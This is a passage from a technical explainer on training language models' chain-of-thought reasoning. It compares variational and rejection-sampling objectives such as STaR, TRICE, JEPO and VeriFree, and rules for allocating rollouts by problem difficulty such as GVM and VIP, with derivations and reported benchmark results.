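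KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The bound is high when $q$ picks chains that make the correct answer likely, without straying far from what the model would write anyway. The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the *posterior*, the distribution of chains given that the answer came out right:

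$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_z}{p}.$$

In the mask problem, suppose the model counts by the day in 30% of rollouts, counts by the outing in 15%, writes the garbled version in 5% and gets a wrong answer in the rest. If each chain determines its answer, the posterior probabilities of the three successful chains are 60%, 30% and 10%. The garbled chain has a nonzero posterior because the posterior depends on whether a chain leads to 12, not on whether its reasoning is sound.

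### Expectation-maximization and rejection sampling

The *expectation-maximization* algorithm (EM) raises the bound by alternating two steps.

- The expectation step keeps the model fixed and sets $q$ to the posterior, which makes the bound equal to $\log p$.
- The maximization step keeps $q$ fixed and trains the model to imitate chains drawn from $q$, each followed by the correct answer.

The second step raises the bound, and $\log p$ is never below the bound, so a full round cannot lower $\log p$. The first small move of the maximization step also follows the exact gradient,

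$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{posterior}}\big[s_z + s_{y^*}\big],$$

where $s_z$ is the score of the chain and $s_{y^*}$ is the score of the correct answer given that chain.

We can't write the posterior down, but we can draw from it by sampling rollouts and discarding the wrong ones. A given chain is sampled and kept with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_z$, and dividing this by the constant $p$ gives the posterior. *Rejection sampling* followed by fine-tuning on the kept chains is therefore EM with a sampled expectation step, and so is expert iteration with a final-answer filter.

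The approximation fails on hard problems. If a rollout is correct with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ rollouts on average to get one correct chain. With 16 rollouts, a problem with $p = 0.5$ yields about eight correct chains, while a problem with $p = 0.01$ yields none 85% of the time and contributes nothing to that round. Over many rounds, the first problem still supplies 50 times as many training chains as the second. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling the correct chains from all problems multiplies each problem's EM gradient by its $p$. Keeping the same number of correct chains per problem would restore the balance among problems that have at least one, but those with none would still be left out unless the algorithm gave hard problems more rollouts.

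### Maximising log-probability or expected reward

The gradients of the two objectives also differ by the factor of $p$, since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. On a single problem, the objectives have the same gradient direction and the same maximum, but across many problems the log-probability gives more weight to those with a low success probability. Suppose an update could raise the success probability either from 0.50 to 0.51 on one problem or from 0.01 to 0.02 on another. The expected reward rises by 0.01 in both cases, but the log-probability rises by 0.02 in the first and by 0.69 in the second.

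In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues prefer the logarithm because a model trained on expected reward may "give up" on questions it cannot yet solve. However, a problem with a misprinted reference answer also has a tiny $p$, and the logarithm gives it a very large weight. In the K-chain model, dividing by $p$ also raises the variance of a one-rollout estimate from about $p(1-p)$ to about $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$, so the hardest problems in a batch would supply most of its noise.

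GRPO lies between the two. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\nabla \log p.$$

The factor on the right rises with $p$, and the variational paper concludes that GRPO favours easy questions. That conclusion holds only when the update is measured relative to $\nabla \log p$. In the K-chain model, the length of $\nabla \log p$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pK)}$, so the dependence on $p$ cancels and GRPO's expected update has the same length on every problem.

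### STaR and TRICE

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early rejection-sampling method. As Phan and colleagues describe it, the model writes one chain per question, always choosing the most probable next token. If the chain reaches a wrong answer, the model can try again with the correct answer as a hint. The model then trains for many steps on the chains that reached the correct answer, and the cycle repeats. The chain's score and the answer's score both get a weight of 1 if the rollout is kept and 0 if it is discarded.

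The long inner loop was a weakness when Phan and colleagues ran STaR on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. The model nearly memorized its chains, so it generated the same ones in the next round and still failed the questions it had failed before.

TRICE keeps one correct chain in memory for each question. The first chain comes from a prompt that may include the answer. Each time the question comes up, the model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly by repeatedly updating a current sample. If the model's parameters are held fixed, the stored chain gradually becomes a draw from the posterior.

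The memory fixes the main fault of rejection sampling, because a hard question contributes a correct chain even when the fresh attempt fails. But the stored chain becomes stale. At $p = 0.01$ the model replaces it only about once in 100 visits, and the parameters, and therefore the posterior, change in the meantime.

TRICE reduces variance with a *control variate*, a term that averages zero but moves with the noise. The gradient estimate is

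$$s_{z'} - \beta\, s_{\tilde z},$$

where $\tilde z$ is the fresh chain, $z'$ is the chain in memory after the update, and $\beta$ is the success rate on the other questions in the batch. If the fresh chain is right, the two are the same and the net weight is $1 - \beta$. If it is wrong, the stored chain has weight 1 and the fresh one $-\beta$, so the model also learns from its failures. As accuracy approaches 100%, nearly all the weights shrink towards zero and so does the variance. There is no separate weight for the answer, because TRICE reads the answer off the end of the chain.

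Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, training only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE scored 72.8%, compared with 67.8% without the control variate, 64.6% for rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored highest at 77.9%, followed by TRICE at 74.7% and STaR at 53.5%. TRICE found a correct chain for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR, so ignoring hard questions is a plausible reason for STaR's low score, but it cannot explain why rejection sampling beat TRICE.

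### LaTRO and JEPO

A simpler choice is to let $q$ be the model's own distribution over chains. The KL term then vanishes and the bound becomes $\mathbb{E}[\log p_z]$, with gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_z \cdot s_z + s_{y^*}\big].$$

The algorithm samples a chain, appends the correct answer from the data set, and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer. The chain's reward is the logarithm of this probability. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the correct answer, with a weight of 1 regardless of the chain.

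LaTRO, from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The reward for a chain is

$$\log p_z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)},$$

minus the average of the same quantity over the other chains for that question. On GSM8K, LaTRO raised Phi-3.5-mini from 72.9% to 87.6%, Mistral-7B from 47.8% to 67.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 80.1%. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions gave 75.8%, 57.2% and 73.2%. Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both methods, which flatters all the trained models.

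JEPO comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. The basic version uses the gradient above with a leave-one-out baseline. The gap between the one-chain bound and $\log p$ is large when chains differ sharply in $p_z$, as they usually do in mathematics, so Tang and colleagues also average over $n$ chains before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n p_{z_i}\right] \le \log p.$$

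With chains split evenly between $p_z = 0.99$ and $p_z = 0.01$, the true value is −0.69. The bound is −2.31 with one chain, −1.50 with two and −0.96 with four. The averaging also changes the weight on a chain's score to $\log \bar p - \log \bar p_{-i}$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_z$ over the group and $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average without chain $i$. The weight on the answer's score becomes $p_{z_i} / \sum_j p_{z_j}$, so most of the supervised training goes to chains that make the correct answer likely.

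Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Llama 3.1 models. A symbolic algebra program checked the answers for the reinforcement learning run. That run had the highest reward on the training problems, followed by JEPO with four chains and then with one. On held-out problems, four-chain JEPO and reinforcement learning did about equally well.

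### VeriFree and its variance reduction

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a chain with $p_z$ instead of its logarithm. If only one answer string counts as correct, the average of $p_z$ over chains is the success probability, so VeriFree has the same objective as training with an answer check. It differs only in how it estimates the gradient.

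The variance reduction is an instance of *Rao-Blackwellization*, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the randomness. Without a baseline, one checked rollout contributes

$$\hat G_{\text{check}} = \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\,(s_z + s_y).$$

Hold the chain fixed and average over the answers the model might write next. Every wrong answer contributes zero, and the correct one comes up with probability $p_z$, so

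$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G_{\text{check}} \mid z\big] = p_z\,(s_z + s_{y^*}) = \hat G_{\text{VeriFree}}.$$

The two estimators therefore have the same mean. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{check}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{VeriFree}}) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{check}} \mid z)\big],$$

and the last term cannot be negative. Given the chain, $\hat G_{\text{check}}$ is either $s_z + s_{y^*}$, with probability $p_z$, or zero. The saving is therefore exactly

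$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\,\|s_z + s_{y^*}\|^2\big].$$

In practice, VeriFree subtracts the average $p_z$ of the other chains from the weight on $s_z$ and keeps $p_z$ as the weight on $s_{y^*}$. Tang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with this baseline.

The guarantee does not specify the size of the reduction in variance, but the earlier split between chain noise and answer noise implies that it is small when the chain nearly determines the answer. If $p_z$ is 0.99 for some chains and 0.01 for the rest, with a baseline of 0.5 and scores of similar length, VeriFree removes about 4% of the variance, roughly what 4% more rollouts would achieve. If the values were 0.7 and 0.3, it would remove 84%. It removes none if $p_z$ is always 0 or 1, which Phan and colleagues assumed when they built TRICE because a good chain "should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer".

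For mathematics, the tree-branching measurement described earlier gives only a loose upper bound, because its continuations included written working as well as the answer. VeriFree cuts the text immediately before the answer, where less should remain undecided. Questions in words leave more undecided. In one VeriFree training question, about a hazard label with a skull and crossbones, the chain mentions both "Class 6" and "Division 6.1", so the model could reasonably write either, although the reference answer is "Class 6".

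Zhou and colleagues report that VeriFree reached higher accuracy in fewer steps than training with a learned verifier, and they attribute this to its lower gradient variance. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could misjudge answers, and the verifier-based run also had penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length.

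### Answers with several correct forms

VeriFree is no longer equivalent to an answer check when an answer has several correct forms. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5" and the model, after a perfect chain, writes "8/5" half the time and "1.6" the other half. An answer check that recognises both forms gives a reward of 1 every time. VeriFree gives the chain 0.5 and trains the model to stop writing "1.6", so some of the gradient is spent on changing the model's notation.

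Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of including equivalent answers by collecting them for 12,000 MATH training problems and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them. Including them helped only slightly. But mathematical answers are short and fairly standard, and the main VeriFree training set included only answers of fewer than seven tokens, so these tests provide little evidence about answers that can be phrased in many ways.

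Adding up the probabilities of all the correct forms would solve the problem, but it requires a list of them, and sampling from that list brings noise back. One estimator discussed in the variational paper picks one of $m$ correct forms at random and multiplies its probability by $m$. Let $P$ be the total probability of all the correct forms after a given chain. In the worst case, the model puts all of $P$ on one form, and the variance is $(m-1)P^2$. Sampling an answer and checking it has variance $P(1-P)$. With ten forms and $P = 0.9$, the variances are 7.29 and 0.09. An answer check that recognises every form works much better in this case, and Tang and colleagues also favour reinforcement learning when a good checker exists.

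### VeriFree against a verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last column averages the paper's six mathematics tests. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first for VeriFree and then for training with the learned verifier.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | Mathematics |
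|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 46.9 / 47.0 | 24.8 / 24.5 | 30.3 / 36.4 | 39.8 / 43.2 |
| 4B | 63.5 / 63.0 | 35.1 / 34.3 | 42.4 / 44.4 | 52.4 / 48.3 |
| 8B | 67.2 / 65.9 | 38.0 / 37.1 | 44.4 / 43.9 | 57.6 / 54.3 |

On the two large general tests, the methods score within 1.3 points of each other, and both are far above the base models, which scored 33.3%, 47.2% and 59.8% on MMLU-Pro. The mathematics results are erratic. More than half of VeriFree's lead at 4B comes from GSM8K, where the verifier-trained model scored 72.5%, slightly below the base model. At 8B, VeriFree beat the verifier-trained model by ten points on the AMC competition, but on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, it scored 30.5%, below even the base model's 38.2%. These results suggest that VeriFree roughly matches a learned verifier without the need to run one. The table does not compare it with the rule-based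 checks that most mathematics training uses.

### A learned posterior

STaR and TRICE show the model the answer when it struggles to find a correct chain. A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to write chains with the answer in view, so that it approximates the posterior directly. When Phan and colleagues tried this, the second model at first learned to write empty chains. After careful tuning, it wrote much the same chain as the original model, including the mistakes, and then gave the correct answer at the end. The KL divergence between the two models was about 0.61 up to the final-answer section and 42.5 within it.

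*Variational Reasoning* tries to avoid such shortcuts by changing what the second model learns from. The original model writes the chains, without seeing the answer, and the second model learns to imitate them in proportion to $p_z$. It therefore sees examples of successful reasoning and not its own shortcuts. Once trained, it writes eight chains per problem with the answer as a hint, and the final model trains on these with weights. Chain $k$ has

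$$w_k = \frac{\rho_k}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_k \mid x)}{q(z_k \mid x, y^*)}\;p_{z_k},$$

and $w_k$ multiplies both the chain's score and the answer's score. The ratio corrects for the fact that the chains came from $q$.

This ratio can become extreme over a long chain. If the original model gives each of 5,000 tokens 1% less probability than $q$ does, the ratio is about $10^{-22}$, and small differences between chains would give one of them nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the ratio's $L$-th root for a chain of $L$ tokens, which gives 0.99 here. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate.

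The data set had about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with long chains written by stronger models. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning on those chains, and 55.7% after training with the variational method. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.5% and 62.8%. When the chains came from a model that had not seen the answer, the 4B average was 48.2%, so showing the model the answer helped. The paper's reinforcement learning baseline used different data, so it is unclear whether the learned posterior beats sampling more rollouts and checking them.

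### Training the right answer onto a wrong chain

The table lists the weights side by side. Here $R$ is the outcome reward, and $b$ is a baseline computed from the other rollouts.

| Method | Source of the chains | Weight on the chain's score | Weight on the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with an answer check | current model | $R - b$ | $R - b$ |
| STaR, rejection sampling | correct rollouts | 1 | 1 |
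| TRICE | memory and current model | 1 for the stored chain, $-\beta$ for the fresh one | none |
| LaTRO | current model | $\log p_z - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0) - b$ | 1 |
| JEPO, one-chain bound | current model | $\log p_z - b$ | 1 |
| JEPO, $n$-chain bound | current model | $\log \bar p - \log \bar p_{-i}$ | $p_{z_i}/\sum_j p_{z_j}$ |
| VeriFree | current model | $p_z - b$ | $p_z$ |
| Variational reasoning | second model that sees the answer | $w_k$ | $w_k$ |

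The VeriFree paper objects to the weight of 1 that LaTRO and one-chain JEPO have in the last column. Suppose a chain concludes that there are 7 apples, when the correct answer is 6. Both methods lower the probability of this chain, but they also train the model at full strength to write "6" after it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree uses $p_z$ as the weight, so if the model gives "6" a probability of 0.001 after that chain, the supervised term is a thousandth as strong.

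The objection is weaker against JEPO as Tang and colleagues run it. For short answers, they multiply the supervised term by a coefficient between 0 and 0.01, which nearly removes it. The $n$-chain bound also shifts weight towards the better chains in the group, but it doesn't remove the problem completely, because the weights always add up to 1. If all four chains conclude that there are 7 apples, the supervised term still trains the model with a total weight of 1, before the coefficient is applied, to answer "6".

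A separate drawback of the logarithm is that it gives wrong chains very different weights. A chain with $p_z = 10^{-6}$ has a reward of −13.8, and one with $p_z = 10^{-12}$ has −27.6. VeriFree gives both almost zero. JEPO handles the wide range by dividing the advantages by their standard deviation and clipping them to between −1 and 1.

### Data without checkable answers

All the methods that use $p_z$ need a reference answer but no program to check it, so they can in principle learn from proofs, essays or ordinary conversations. But VeriFree's reward can practically vanish when the answer is long. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of $7 \times 10^{-10}$.

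*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from the individual token probabilities instead. Let $c_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th token of the reference answer, given the chain and the earlier answer tokens. Easy tokens dominate the plain average of the $c_i$. Suppose an answer has 99 tokens with probability 0.99 and one decisive token with probability 0.1. A chain that raises the decisive token's probability to 0.9 increases the average by only 0.008.

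One version of their method, Native Reasoning Training (NRT), uses a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i \propto -\log c_i^{\text{empty}},$$

where $c_i^{\text{empty}}$ is the token's probability after an empty chain. The decisive token now has 70% of the total weight, and the same chain raises the reward by 0.56. The weight on the chain's score is this reward, minus the reward for an empty chain and with negative values set to zero, normalised within the group. The weight on each answer token's score is $w_i c_i$. Another version uses the geometric mean of the $c_i$, which a single very unlikely token can pull down sharply.

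Wang and colleagues trained three models on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general instruction data set, and reran the JEPO and VeriFree objectives on the same data. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.3% across the nine benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning, 45.7% with VeriFree's reward, 46.5% with JEPO's, 48.8% with the plain average and 54.5% with NRT's weighted sum. The geometric mean did best on Mistral-7B. With the plain average, the chains of both Llama models shrank to short, repetitive text, which fits the argument that easy tokens dominate that reward.

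The reruns are also relevant to the seven-apples objection, because the JEPO version put the full weight of 1 on the answer. On Mistral-7B, GSM8K scores were 8.3% with the JEPO objective and 56.7% with VeriFree's. On Llama-3.2-3B they were 22.3% and 37.0%, and on Llama-3.1-8B both were about 54%. The results on two of the three models therefore fit the objection, although the objectives also differ in how they reward the chain.

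The nine benchmarks include mathematics, programming and question answering, where answers are checkable, so the gains show that uncheckable data can teach skills useful on checkable tasks. There is less direct evidence on uncheckable tasks. Tang and colleagues used JEPO to train a model on mathematical proofs, and it gave the reference proofs a higher probability than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did. But JEPO's training objective raises something close to this probability, and a model can give a known proof a higher probability without getting better at writing correct proofs.

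## How unequal problem difficulty adds to the noise

Training runs usually give every problem the same number of rollouts, even though the model may solve one problem nine times in ten and another only one time in fifty. This wastes rollouts because many groups produce no gradient and the noise in the others varies by problem. Moving rollouts from one problem to another can therefore lower the total noise.

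### Groups in which every rollout agrees

RLOO and GRPO get no gradient from a group in which all $G$ rollouts are right or all are wrong. For a problem with success probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| $p$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
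| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 95% of the time is as wasteful as one it solves 5% of the time.

Real problem sets contain many problems with $p$ near 0 or 1. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 competition-style problems eight times before any training. The model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17.1%. When training then drew problems at random, the share of all-agree groups was 62% with 4 rollouts per problem, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the group size removed only about a fifth of the all-agree groups, because most of them come from problems with $p$ very close to 0 or 1.

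DAPO, the GRPO variant with different length normalisation, also filters these groups out. It generates groups for more problems than it needs, drops those whose rewards are all equal, and continues until the batch is full. Suppose half of all groups have mixed rewards. The other half contribute zero to the gradient, so the average over the mixed groups is exactly twice the average over all groups. The expected gradient of a filtered batch therefore has the same direction as that of an unfiltered batch and twice the length. With plain gradient steps, filtering is close to doubling both the batch size and the learning rate.

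The dropped rollouts still use compute. In Koyluoglu's test, DAPO generated 137 rollouts per step to fill a batch of 8 problems with 8 rollouts each. It reached 42.5% on 500 held-out problems, compared with 40.2% when training on random problems with 64 rollouts per step. An unfiltered batch of 16 problems, which uses nearly as much compute as DAPO, reached 41.4%, so the larger batch alone may explain about half of the gain.

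Predicting which groups will agree would avoid that computation. GRESO, as Koyluoglu describes it, is more likely to skip a problem the more all-agree groups it has recently produced in a row. This works only if the same problem comes up repeatedly. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, each problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times on average, so he pools problems of similar difficulty and keeps one running estimate for each pool.

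### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this changes how much each problem counts. Since the scores average zero and $\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \nabla p$, the average score of a correct rollout is $\nabla p / p$ and that of a wrong one is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Inserting these into GRPO's formula gives an expected update of

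$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts in the group. In a very large group, the weight on $\nabla p$ is the $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ given earlier, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In groups of ordinary size the effect is much milder. The table shows the weight of each problem relative to one with $p = 0.5$.

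| $p$ | No division | Division, $G = 8$ | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

With eight rollouts, a mixed group has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies an advantage by at most about three. Also, most groups on a hard problem are all-agree groups, where every advantage is zero and the division changes nothing.

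Dividing by the group's standard deviation also evens out the noise across problems. In very large groups it removes the factor $p(1-p)$ from the variance, as described earlier, so splitting rollouts equally is close to optimal if score vectors have similar lengths. In smaller groups, the variance is also proportional to the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. Unequal allocation can help more with methods that omit the division, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO.

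### GVM: more rollouts for hard problems

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, derive an allocation for rejection sampling. They call it GVM, for gradient variance minimization. The objective is the log-probability of the correct answer. For problem $i$, with $n_i$ rollouts and success probability $p_i$, the gradient estimate is

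$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n_i p_i} \sum_{\text{correct } j} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the whole rollout. Dividing by $n_i p_i$, the expected number of correct rollouts, makes the estimate unbiased.

Let $G_i^2$ be the mean squared length of the score over correct rollouts (the subscript distinguishes $G_i$ from the group size $G$). Each rollout adds a score to the sum with probability $p_i$ and adds nothing otherwise, so its mean squared contribution is $p_i G_i^2$. There are $n_i$ independent rollouts, and the factor in front of the sum enters squared:

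$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) \le \frac{n_i\, p_i\, G_i^2}{(n_i p_i)^2} = \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\, n_i}.$$

This is an upper bound because it does not subtract the squared length of the mean. On real problems the noise in one rollout is usually far larger than the signal, so the bound should be close.

With a fixed budget of $N$ rollouts, the task is to minimise $\sum_i G_i^2/(p_i n_i)$ subject to $\sum_i n_i = N$. One extra rollout on problem $i$ lowers the sum by about $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$. At the optimum this saving must be the same for every problem, since otherwise moving a rollout would help, and therefore

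$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

A problem that the model solves one time in 100 gets ten times as many rollouts as one it always solves, given equal gradient sizes. The rule breaks down for hopeless problems. If the reference answer is misprinted, $p_i$ is close to zero and the problem would absorb most of the budget. Yao and colleagues therefore multiply each problem's term in the sum by $1/(1 + \alpha/p_i^\beta)$, which changes the solution to

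$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\beta-1}}}.$$

They set $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$. With equal gradient sizes, the allocation then peaks at $p \approx 0.03$, where it is about 2.8 times the allocation for $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.002$ it equals the allocation for $p = 0.5$ again, and it falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero.

GVM has to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$ from preliminary rollouts, which brings back the problem of all-agree groups. With eight preliminary rollouts, a problem with $p = 0.05$ has a 66% chance of yielding no correct one, which leaves nothing from which to estimate $G_i$. With 32, the chance is 19%. Yao and colleagues found that the average training reward was lower than without GVM when they used 32 preliminary rollouts, and higher when they used eight. They explain that larger preliminary samples include at least one correct solution for more of the hard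 problems, which then receive more of the budget.

### VIP: more rollouts for half-solved problems

In variance-informed predictive allocation (VIP), Nguyen and colleagues start from the policy gradient of the success probability and derive a different rule. They study the variance of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j Z_j$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts, $A_j$ is the leave-one-out advantage of rollout $j$, and $Z_j$ is the length of its score vector, averaged over tokens.

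The advantages in a group add up to zero, so only the deviations of the $Z_j$ from their common mean matter. If those deviations are independent of the rewards and have variance $\sigma_Z^2$, the cross terms vanish, leaving

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_j \mathbb{E}[A_j^2]\,\sigma_Z^2.$$

Each advantage is one reward minus the average of $n-1$ others, so its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\frac{n}{n-1}$. Rewards of +1 and −1 have variance $4p(1-p)$, which gives the formula quoted earlier:

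$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}.$$

Replacing vectors with their lengths makes the constant unreliable, but the dependence on $p$ can be derived without doing so. With 0-or-1 rewards and the exact baseline, the mean squared length of a one-rollout estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(R-p)^2\,\|s\|^2]$, where $s$ is the score. If $\|s\|^2$ is uncorrelated with correctness, this equals $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$.

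The argument depends on whether correct and wrong rollouts have gradients of similar length. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 600 questions with 16 rollouts each, at three points in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They computed the correlation between reward and gradient length for each question, then combined the results into one significance test per checkpoint. The p-values were 0.73, 0.11 and 0.22, and a second way of combining the results gave 0.79, 0.40 and 0.21. All are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

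The test did not detect a correlation, but this does not show that there is none. With 16 rollouts, the correlation for a single question has a standard error of about 0.26, and it is undefined when all rollouts receive the same reward. The test also averaged gradients over tokens. If an algorithm sums over tokens instead, and wrong attempts are longer, the wrong attempts will tend to have larger gradients.

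The rule still works well when its assumptions hold only roughly. If wrong rollouts have twice the squared gradient length of correct ones, the factor $p(1-p)$ becomes $p(1-p)(1+p)$. The best allocation depends on the square root of the variance, so the extra $1+p$ changes the relative allocation between an easy problem and a hard one by a factor of at most $\sqrt 2$.

Minimising the sum of the variances by the same argument as for GVM gives

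$$n_i - 1 \propto \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

if $\sigma_Z^2$ is the same for every problem. Nguyen and colleagues assume this too, and two tests for unequal variances found no significant differences. They also require at least three rollouts per problem and set an upper limit. To predict $p_i$ before generating anything, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here infers a problem's success rate from recent results on problems with similar wording. This adds about 1% to the training time.

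### Two problems and 32 rollouts

Take one problem with $p = 0.5$ and another with $p = 0.05$, with equal gradient sizes and 32 rollouts to divide between them.

GVM without its regularizer uses the weights $1/\sqrt{0.5} = 1.41$ and $1/\sqrt{0.05} = 4.47$, which give about 8 and 24 rollouts. With the regularizer, the split is about 9 and 23. VIP first gives each problem one rollout and divides the other 30 using the weights $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{0.0475} = 0.218$. The totals are about 22 and 10.

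The next table scores each split by both criteria, with the equal split set to 100.

| Rollouts for $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.05$ | GVM's variance bound | VIP's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 and 24 (GVM) | 79 | 190 |
| 22 and 10 (VIP) | 152 | 87 |

Each rule modestly lowers the variance of its own gradient estimate and raises the other's by much more. Neither rule contains an error; they differ because GVM estimates the gradient of $\log p$ and VIP estimates the gradient of $p$, and the first is the second divided by $p$. Dividing an estimate by $p$ divides its variance by $p^2$, which multiplies the variance by 400 for a problem with $p = 0.05$ but only by 4 for one with $p = 0.5$. If VIP used the log-probability, its weights would be $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the split would be about 7 and 25, almost the same as GVM's. The small remaining difference comes mainly from the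 baseline, which GVM's estimator lacks.

The right allocation therefore depends on which of the two objectives training should pursue, and variance calculations cannot settle that.

The square root in these rules also matters. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, derive that the number of rollouts should be proportional to the standard deviation of a problem's gradient. But their method, DynaMO, allocates in proportion to an estimate of $p(1-p)$, which behaves like the variance. In the example this gives about 27 and 5 rollouts. If $n_i = N\sigma_i^2/\sum_k \sigma_k^2$, every problem's term $\sigma_i^2/n_i$ is the same, and over $m$ problems they add up to $m\sum_k \sigma_k^2/N$, which is also the total for an equal split. So if gradient variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, DynaMO's rule gives no lower total than an equal split, apart from the effect of its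 upper and lower limits.

DynaMO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 29.0% to 32.7%. But it also rescales the advantages of individual tokens, so this comparison does not show that the allocation caused the gain.

### Training with unequal allocations

Yao and colleagues tested GVM on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recomputed the allocation every ten steps and added it to GRPO and to RAFT++, a version of rejection sampling with PPO-style clipping. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

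| Model | RAFT++ | RAFT++ with GVM | GRPO | GRPO with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| 7B | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The gains are clear on the small model and nearly absent on the large one. On the small model, RAFT++ with GVM also learned about twice as fast, measured in update steps, with 8 rollouts per problem and about four times as fast with 32. But GVM used as many rollouts for its preliminary estimates as for training. Unless it reused those rollouts, halving the number of steps left the total number of rollouts unchanged, and quartering the steps cut the total by about half.

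The GRPO results reflect two changes, because hard problems received more weight in the update as well as more rollouts. To give a problem 24 rollouts, Yao and colleagues ran six copies of it as separate groups of four, and each copy counted as its own problem. Small groups also make poor use of the extra rollouts. On a problem with $p = 0.05$, a group of four has an 81% chance of being all wrong, compared with 29% for a single group of 24.

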